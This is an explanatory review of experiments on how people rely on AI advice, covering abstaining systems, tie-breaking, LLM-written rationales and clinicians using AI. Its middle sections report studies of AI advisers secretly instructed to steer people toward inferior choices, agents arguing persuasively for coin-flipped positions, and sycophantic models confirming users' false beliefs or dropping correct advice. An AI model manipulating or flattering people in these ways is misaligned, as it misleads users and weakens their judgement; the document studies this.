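The action signals were always reliable, so the experiment could not show what happens when the named move is a blunder. An attention signal doesn't name a move, so it can't direct a player to a wrong one. It can still fail by marking too many moments, like the alarm that controllers learn to ignore, or by missing an important one. Players who get used to the signals may also think less hard when no signal appears.

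### Systems that withhold some of their advice

A system abstains when it gives no advice on a case, usually because it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a system that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases abstains on the 100 it is least certain about, of which it would have got only 50 right. Its remaining advice is right in 850 of 900 cases, or 94%. The operator handles the other 100 cases alone, and benefits only if they get more than 50 right.

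Abstaining affects the quality of an AI's advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked whether it also changes how people treat the advice they do get. They analysed data from 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. People chose, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice.

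The researchers told half the participants in advance that the AI would give advice only when it judged its input useful. On two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the session, these participants saw only "No advice available." The others got advice every time. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people adopted it.

| Adopted the advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
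|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups, although the fall among the less confident could be due to chance. In the confident group, abstention seems to have prevented a decline more than it produced a gain. When their first answer was wrong, the share who switched, which is equivalent to RAIR in these cases, began at about the same level in both conditions (61% with abstention, 57% without). It then rose to 67% for people whose AI had abstained and fell to 41% for those who got advice every time. This comparison is based on only 182 answers.

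Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people tire of weighing each recommendation against their own opinion, and that abstention gives them a rest. Confident participants reported about 20% less mental burden with the abstaining system. In the statistical model, however, lower burden accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, much less than the 15 in the table. The experiment may also overstate the benefit of abstention, because when the abstaining system gave no advice, the other system recommended switching to a different good option, even if the participant's first choice was already good. The researchers found no evidence that the number of disagreements had discouraged people, but needless suggestions may still have made constant advice more tiresome than usual.

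The advice was always right, so the experiment measures only under-reliance. People who become more receptive after an abstention could also accept more wrong advice. If they are told that the system advises only when it can help, they might reasonably expect its remaining advice to be better than average. In this experiment it was not, because the abstentions were random.

### Evidence for and against each option

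Tim Miller's "evaluative AI" never gives a recommendation. The operator picks the options worth considering, and the system shows the evidence for and against each one. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes this as a change from recommendation-driven to hypothesis-driven decision support.

For the turn and descent, such a system might show that the turn alone would keep A clear of B and save fuel, but that A would pass four miles from C, according to a flight plan filed 20 minutes ago. It would also show that adding the descent widens the gap from C but takes extra work. A controller who knows that C is climbing could dismiss the one point against the turn alone. The system also doesn't need to guess which alternative the operator has in mind, because the operator supplies it.

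When the system gives no recommendation to accept or reject, over-reliance and under-reliance don't apply in their usual sense, so researchers have to compare the accuracy of final decisions. People can still trust the evidence too much. If C's flight plan is out of date, the evidence against the turn is wrong whether or not the system recommends a descent. The operator also has more to read and must weigh the evidence alone, which wastes effort if the system is much better at weighing it.

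Bansal and colleagues showed people evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. Overall accuracy did not improve, but the AI still displayed its preferred answer, so the experiment did not fully test showing both sides without a recommendation.

Fregosi and colleagues designed a more direct comparison, in which medical students and clinicians diagnose ten written cases. For five cases, a simulated system recommends one diagnosis and explains it. For the other five, participants see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification that may be wrong. Either one system presents both diagnoses, or two systems present one each. The researchers planned to measure accuracy, confidence and how much participants felt the decision was their own, but were still collecting data when they described the study in 2025. All participants get the single recommendations first, so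 practice could explain part of any improvement on the later cases. The design also differs from Miller's proposal because the system selects the two diagnoses, and a clinician who has a third in mind gets no evidence about it.

### A second person to break ties

All these arrangements leave one person to settle a disagreement with the system. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a different person does it:

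1. An operator and the system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If the answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and their answer decides it.

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on their ten existing datasets, which contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points on the pooled data.

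The tree made one of the two reliance errors less common and the other more common. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, against 80% for people with advice. The tree still came out ahead because the AI was right in most disagreements. In every 1,000 cases there were about 210 disagreements in which the AI was right and 130 in which it was wrong:

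| How the disagreement is settled | Correct when the AI is right (of 210) | Correct when the AI is wrong (of 130) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides after seeing the advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| Always follow the AI | 210 | 0 | 210 |

On these averages, the tie-breaker did no better than always following the AI would have. The tree's advantage over advice therefore reflects how badly people used the advice as much as how well tie-breakers judged. Unlike always following the AI, using a tie-breaker means that a person has approved every decision. Tie-breakers also catch some of the AI's errors, but they overturn some of its right answers.

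The tree was usually still more accurate than people who had explanations. In 16 further comparisons, it was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. People also had the AI's answer in most of these comparisons. The three comparisons in which the tree was less accurate all came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where an unaided tie-breaker is little better than chance.

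The tie-breaker's skill matters in less extreme cases too. With a tie-breaker from the weakest third, the tree did between 1 and 3.3 points worse than giving advice to the first judge. With one from the strongest third, it did between 5.6 and 17 points better, and the gain was largest when the first judge was among the weakest. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for tie-breaking, since they would see only the disputed cases.

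No one in these data knew they were breaking a tie, because the researchers built the trees afterwards by pairing judgements that people had made alone. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the system had disagreed, and might take more care or try to guess which answer came from the system. Showing the tie-breaker both answers would bring back the problem the tree was meant to avoid.

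### What a second person costs

In the ten sets of data, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the first person would have used advice. Take again the operator who is right 80% of the time, with a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.7, and assume that everyone's errors are independent:

| Correct decisions per 1,000 | System right 90% of the time | System right 97% of the time |
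|---|---|---|
| Operator with advice | 920 | 948 |
| Always follow the system | 900 | 970 |
| Tree, tie-breaker right 80% of the time | 928 | 950 |
| Tree, tie-breaker right 90% of the time | 954 | 972 |
| Cases that need a tie-breaker | 260 | 218 |

If breaking a tie takes three minutes, an equally skilled colleague would need 13 hours to settle the 260 disputed cases and would gain eight correct decisions, which is more than an hour and a half for each. With people who use advice as poorly as those in Berger's data, the figure is about 22 minutes per extra correct decision. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but too long for a routine check. As the system improves, the tie-breaker has to improve too. To do better than following the 97% system, the tie-breaker must be right in more than 89% of disputed cases, which are often the hardest.

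The tree also changes who is responsible. An operator outvoted by the system and a colleague must either carry out a decision they think is wrong or have the right to overrule it. An operator who can overrule it is again deciding whether to take advice.

Most of these arrangements need time that an operator may not have. In the earlier example of two airliners 100 seconds from losing separation, a 30-second delay before the advice appears would take almost a third of that time, and a colleague who needs two minutes would be too late to break the tie. A second controller could judge every conflict in parallel with the first, but would then have to work on all 1,000 cases instead of 260. INSEAD Knowledge gives an imminent mid-air collision as an example of when advice should name the action outright, because the pilot has no time to weigh alternatives. For such cases, the procedure's designers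 have to decide in advance whose answer prevails.

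## Experiments with justifications written by language models

Many of the explanations described so far were highlighted words, diagrams or short sentences prepared by researchers. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write their own explanations. MYCIN could display only the rules it had applied, but a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. It can also reply when the operator objects. The reasons it gives may have played no part in producing the answer, because the model can write them afterwards or to justify another program's advice.

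Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that these models rarely give an answer alone. They think this is probably because people prefer longer answers and developers train models on people's preferences. An operator who asks a language model for advice will therefore usually get a justification too, whether or not anyone has tested how it affects the operator's judgement.

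### Faithful, sound and useful rationales

A written justification, or rationale, is faithful if it reports what in fact produced the output. It is sound if its claims are true and support the conclusion, and useful if it helps the reader tell right advice from wrong. A rationale can have one of these qualities without the others, as some possible rationales for aircraft A's descent show:

| Rationale | Faithful? | Sound? | Useful? |
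|---|---|---|---|
| C is level at A's height. (The system used an old flight plan, and C is climbing.) | Yes | No | Yes, if the controller knows about the climb |
| C is level at A's height. (This is true, but the system advised a descent because controllers often order one at this crossing.) | No | Yes | Yes, because the radar confirms it |
| Four correct paragraphs about every aircraft nearby | Yes | Yes | No, because there is no time to read them |
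| A descent gives the best overall traffic picture. | Unknown | Unknown | No, because the controller can't check it |

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly distinguishes faithfulness, plausibility and utility. An explanation is plausible if it seems coherent and understandable to people, so it can be plausible without being sound.

Developers can test whether a rationale is faithful by changing the input. If the rationale cites aircraft C, they can remove C from the simulated traffic and run the system again. If the system still advises the descent, C was probably not the reason, though it could have been if another aircraft was also reason enough by itself.

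The test is harder to apply to a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Researchers have proposed several measures of whether that reasoning is faithful, but part of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* checks whether those measures are reliable. A good score on one of them therefore gives an operator only weak assurance. A model can also solve a problem without writing out any reasoning, which leaves no written steps to compare with the rationale.

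### Screening proposals with and without reasons

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes an experiment with people used to screening proposals. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 proposals from a health competition run by MIT Solve and decided which should go forward. Some worked without AI, some saw only whether the language model GPT-4 would pass or fail the proposal, and some also saw its reasons.

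Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington, have published several versions of their results. One of these, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), analyses 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than screeners without it, especially when it recommended rejection. Screeners with AI also made better decisions, but those who saw written reasons did no better than those who saw only the recommendation.

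In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), the reasons given with recommendations mattered most on subjective criteria, such as the quality of an idea. On those criteria, screeners followed recommendations with reasons 12 percentage points more often than recommendations without them. These are also the criteria on which screeners have the least to check the reasons against.

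A newer version of the analysis is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with rationales did not. The analysis measured decision quality by agreement with a panel of four experts, as Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* explains. With rationales, screeners wrongly accepted fewer proposals but wrongly rejected substantially more. The two versions differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI, but in both, adding a rationale was no better than giving the recommendation alone.

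A wrongly rejected proposal is a case of over-reliance only if the model had recommended rejecting it. The researchers found that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly overrules the model's recommendation, so such cases seem to have been common here. They think screeners read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves.

They also link the effect to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. For someone choosing proposals, rejection is the cautious option. If rationales mainly strengthen cautious advice, they might lead a controller to order more needless descents, which do little harm. If rationales strengthen all advice, they would also persuade controllers to skip necessary descents. The experiment can't show which would happen, and its screeners, unlike controllers, had no instrument that could prove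 the model wrong. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may write more persuasive reasons or make fewer mistakes.

### Reasons that did not produce the advice

In two other experiments, the researchers chose what the model would recommend, so they knew that the stated reasons were not the cause of the advice.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, who use data to work out whether a policy had an effect. Each analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. Its rationales could therefore be sound, but they were not faithful, because the coin flip had determined its preference.

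Across the four analytical decisions, the practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Those who had already taken a side were much more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other one. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But by then the earlier choices had shaped the results. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those four choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

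More than half of the practitioners felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Neither option was wrong, so this was not over-reliance. But it suggests that an operator's good reasons for a decision may come from the system, so they are poor evidence that the operator judged the case independently.

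Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the other experiment, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. In it, 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. A neutral adviser tried to help, while two others had secret instructions to promote an inferior option, one of them using established techniques of influence.

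The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, the shift was as large as 38 percentage points, yet 87% and 79% of people called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Asking operators whether a system's explanations are helpful would therefore be a poor way to detect that it is leading them to worse choices.

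These figures show how little a reader can learn about the cause of advice from the reasons given for it. But some of the inferior options were products that didn't exist, and anyone who searched for one could have found this out without knowing the adviser's motives. The figures don't predict how often operators will follow an ordinary advisory system's mistakes, because such a system has no secret instruction to mislead.

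### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Written rationales can also reduce both reliance errors at once. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each question, and the researchers arranged for six of the ten suggestions to be right. To correct a wrong suggestion, participants had to reject it and find the right answer.

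| What people saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 60%. Only the group that saw the model's written explanations scored higher. By overriding the model, this group gained 19 correct answers per 100 questions and lost about six. The group that saw only the model's answer gained 11 and lost 22 or 23.

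One likely reason is that readers could check each step of the argument against the question. But Bansal and colleagues, whose study supplied the expert explanations in the table, found no such benefit with questions from the same test. The benefit may instead have come from clarity, since readers rated the model's explanations as clearer. Each group had only 20 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

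The advantage disappeared when Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. The AI was again right 60% of the time. People corrected 16.2% of its errors when they saw a written explanation and 37.5% when they saw the probability of each option, though this difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the kinds of support.

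A smaller experiment with 27 people separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. People solved 37.0% of the puzzles on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

A controller's problem is more like the puzzles in that the evidence is a picture and the rationale is text. The reader has to spend time finding the part of the picture that each sentence refers to. If the radar display highlighted aircraft C when the rationale mentioned it, the controller would have less searching to do.

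### Source links and visible contradictions

Readers who can't judge an argument by its wording may do better if it points them to outside sources. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT to see which features of its answers made them rely on it. They then tested those features on 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose answers came from real chatbots. Some answers were right and some wrong, and they appeared with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

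Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong, which reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. Source links increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not add the contradictions. They occurred naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. An operator can treat a contradiction as a warning, but a consistent rationale is not a sign of correct advice, because a better writer, human or machine, contradicts itself less often even when it is wrong.

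### Stated uncertainty and the evidence itself

Links help only people who open them, and in earlier experiments people opened them only 10% to 28% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, put the evidence on the same screen as the advice. The 208 participants each saw eight claims, with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty score and two documents they could open with a click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

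One group saw a rationale that defended the verdict. A second saw a rationale that explained why the AI was more or less certain by pointing out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The third saw only the verdict and the score.

The claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics shows the difference between the two kinds of rationale. The AI judged the claim true with 73% certainty, although one of the documents states that not all tea bags do. The rationale defending the verdict quoted the document's figures on plastic in most brands and left out the exceptions. The rationale about uncertainty quoted the exceptions, which Toulmin would have called a rebuttal.

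| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and score only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Rationale for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Rationale about uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The differences in how the groups used the verdicts were small enough to be due to chance, so neither rationale clearly reduced either error. In all three groups, people were about 2.4 or 2.5 times as likely to decline a wrong verdict as a right one. This is better than the 1.4 to 1.6 in the used-car experiment, probably because people could read the evidence here. Another reason may be that declining had no penalty, whereas an operator can't always call for more research.

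People opened fewer documents when they had a rationale summarizing the evidence, and their decisions were about as good as without one. This saves time when the summary is accurate. Over a longer period it could become a risk, if operators get used to summaries and no longer open the evidence by the time a misleading summary appears.

People used 63% of verdicts with high certainty scores and 47% of those with low scores, even though the researchers had chosen claims for which both kinds of verdict were wrong equally often. Results were similar for the logic questions, where people who saw probabilities corrected slightly more wrong answers but followed fewer right ones. As with the confidence scores described earlier, stated uncertainty helps only if it is well calibrated.

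Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. Both relationships were weak, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation between people, and they don't show whether the trust or the behavior came first. One participant described checking the claims because of a lack of trust. If that is typical, the people who most need to look at the evidence are the least likely to. A designer could show everyone the most important piece of evidence without requiring a click.

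### Arguments for more than one side

A system could also present the case for each option. Okoone reports that the proposal-screening researchers suggest testing reasons to accept a proposal alongside reasons to reject it. This approach is close to Miller's evaluative AI, which makes no recommendation.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared that approach with ordinary recommendations in an experiment with 290 people. Both groups performed equally well, but they made different errors. Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before deciding, for experts as much as for novices. A recommendation could therefore move a controller from mostly ordering needless descents to mostly missing necessary ones without changing the controller's average accuracy.

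Evaluative AI kept people's standards of evidence steadier but did not reduce the total number of errors. Whether the steadier standard is an advantage depends on which type of error is worse.

People may be more open to an opposing argument if it starts from their own priorities. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, first measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire. They then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. Suppose someone who values kindness over achievement must choose between a friend's party and preparing for work:

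| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the decision and the reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Matches only the decision | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Matches only the reasons | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

People most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option. The preference disappeared when they chose an adviser for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates. They also declined all three advisers more often as the adviser's role grew, in 12% of cases when they would only consult it, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

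The first result suggests that a rationale should address the operator's goals. A controller who wants to keep an altitude free for a later arrival may listen to an argument that the recommended descent also serves that purpose, and ignore one about fuel. But the dilemmas had no right answers, so the study measured what people liked, not whether they relied on the right advice. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some people who chose the "opposing" adviser may have agreed with it.

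A rationale tailored to the operator's goals could also be more persuasive when it is wrong. Also showing the strongest reason against the advice would offset some of this, if the operator has time to read both.

### When the model gives in

Language models can also make the opposite mistake and drop correct advice when the operator objects. Kim and colleagues note that many studies have found models changing their answers when people challenge them or even just repeat the question. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy.

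Training is one cause, because developers use people's ratings of answers to improve a model, and people often like to hear that they are right. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In some, the assistant emphatically confirmed users' false beliefs, such as elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. Severe cases of this kind of distortion occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average. Training a model on these ratings could make the problem worse.

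These were consumer conversations, often about relationships or health, so they can't show how often a model would withdraw its advice when a controller or a plant operator objects. The effect on accuracy can be calculated for an assumed rate. In the earlier example, the operator is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, and they disagree in 260 of every 1,000 cases. Suppose the operator objects in every disagreement and keeps their own plan whenever the model withdraws its advice. When the model maintains its advice, the operator has the usual RAIR of 0.8 and RSR of 0.7.

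| How the model responds to objections | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Never gives in | 920 |
| Gives in half the time, whoever is right | 860 |
| Gives in to 80% of correct objections and 10% of mistaken ones | 925 |
| The same, and the operator accepts the advice whenever the model stands firm | 946 |

A model that switches to the operator's plan at random does more harm than one that never changes its advice, and it also creates false reassurance. When the two disagree, the operator's plan has a 31% chance of being right, and a random switch leaves that chance unchanged. Yet the operator now sees the model agreeing, perhaps with a well-written argument for the plan. This is worse than silence from a critiquing system, because silence from an independent program means that it reached the same answer by itself.

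A model that responds to the content of an objection is much more useful. If the controller objects that C is already climbing, the model should reconsider the descent because it has a new fact. Saying only that the descent is unnecessary just adds pressure to agree. Developers could test for this by sending a model the same objection with and without a new fact, both when its first answer was right and when it was wrong. An interface could also keep the original advice on the screen and show which fact led the model to change it.

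### Claims that the operator can check

An operator usually can't tell whether a rationale is faithful, so its useful parts are the claims the operator can check against a source outside the model. For example, a controller can use radar to check the claim that "C is level at A's height, according to a flight plan filed 20 minutes ago." Even an unfaithful rationale can contain claims like this. However, confirming one claim is not enough if the model has left out a more important one, as it did with the tea bags.

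The evidence has to come from an independent source. If the same model writes the rationale and summarises the flight plan, a mistake in the summary will seem to confirm the rationale. Links and quotations can be wrong too. Kim and colleagues cite work that found inaccurate and even invented sources in answers from language models. In the fact-checking study, one rationale about football captains' armbands credited the first document with a passage that appears only in the second, even though the researchers had reviewed the text.

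Participants in that study also tended to believe evidence that contained statistics, although the documents did not name their sources. A precise figure is easier to check than a vague statement, but only if the reader knows where it came from. An operator's interface should therefore show the instrument or record behind each figure, and the time of the reading, as close as possible to the claim the figure supports.

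## Experiments with clinicians

Clinicians resemble controllers more than crowd workers do. They have years of training, are responsible for the result, and often have information about the case that the system lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chest X-rays. A cloudy patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. A system that reads only the image can't take the cough into account.

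Researchers have also tested far more clinicians than controllers. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical. Two of the experiments described here had 457 and 227 participants, while MUFASA had 16 controllers and MAHALO's analysis covered 32.

### Heatmaps of a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, which JAMA published in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

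Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

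| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, and even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the original loss.

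The heatmaps did reveal the model's bias, because they highlighted low bone density outside the lungs when the model responded to age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To catch the error, they had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia, work out what the model was responding to, and then discount its prediction. A heatmap is a kind of trace that shows which parts of the image influenced the model's prediction but not what it inferred from them. A line of text reading "this prediction rests mainly on signs of the patient's age" would have saved the clinicians most of that work.

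Many participants also had no reason to look for this kind of error, since nearly 67% didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. The researchers thought that clinicians might need more training with the explanations, and that images might be a poor way to describe what a model is doing.

Heatmaps have added little to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an image explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

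### Wrong suggestions and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

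*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar test on brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. In some cases, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
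|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Each brain-scan figure is based on only 30 readings.

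The mammography figures probably overstate the danger in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and warns against applying the results directly to real use. The published comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how often the same radiologists would have erred with no suggestion.

A real system may also make far fewer mistakes. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Accuracy fell after AI help in 32 readings, 12 of which met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. This is reassuring for patients, but it is weak evidence about the pathologists' judgement, because they would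 have been wrong in only 2.3% of readings even if they had copied all the AI's mistakes.

AI can also give wrong advice by missing a finding. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which the AI wrongly indicated that mammograms with cancer were clear. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Explanations of findings can't prevent these errors of omission, because the AI has reported no finding to explain.

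The experienced controllers in the ARTIMATION trials trusted their own solution until it was proven wrong. A radiologist who did the same would do well on a test that scores only responses to wrong suggestions, but would also reject good advice.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays and to say whether each needed treatment or follow-up. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and in some cases they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

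The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history did, reducing their average error by 4%. The radiologists did move their estimates closer to the AI's. With its predictions, they were more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

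More information can't harm someone who weighs it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that would account for this pattern. They estimated that, on a scale where 1 is full weight, the radiologists gave a weight of 0.88 to their own reading and 0.26 to the AI's. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though the instructions explained that the AI used only the same X-ray they were reading. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect.

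A small example shows how each mistake leads to wrong decisions. Suppose a radiologist orders follow-up whenever pneumonia is more likely than not.

- **Too little weight.** The radiologist sees nothing unusual and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI has detected a faint patch that the radiologist missed, which multiplies the odds by nine. The correct odds are 9 to 4, or 69%. A radiologist who gives this evidence a quarter of its weight multiplies the odds by the fourth root of nine, about 1.7, and arrives at only 30%.
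- **The same evidence twice.** The radiologist sees a patch that triples the odds from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, or 43%. The AI has reacted to the same patch, so its prediction adds nothing. A radiologist who takes it for separate evidence triples the odds again and arrives at 69%.

| | Correct probability | Radiologist's estimate | Wrong decisions per 100 such patients, correct weighing | Wrong decisions per 100 such patients, with the mistake |
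|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little weight | 69% | 30% | 31 | 69 |
| The same evidence twice | 43% | 69% | 43 | 57 |

The mistakes can also offset each other. A radiologist who counted the same patch twice but gave the AI a quarter of its weight would end up just under 50%, and so make the right decision. Telling clinicians to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their decisions worse. They also need to know whether the AI has found anything they haven't already taken into account. The radiologists saw only probabilities, so the experiment did not test an explanation that would tell them this.

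*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people respond too little to AI predictions mainly because they are overconfident in their own judgement, and less because they doubt the AI. An explanation that argues for the system's reliability would therefore address the less important cause. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which combines a separate experiment with a new analysis of the radiologists' data, also found that people gave AI too little weight.

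According to later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI, while experience did not reliably predict who gained. This suggests giving clinicians regular feedback on their unaided readings, so that they learn where they are weak.

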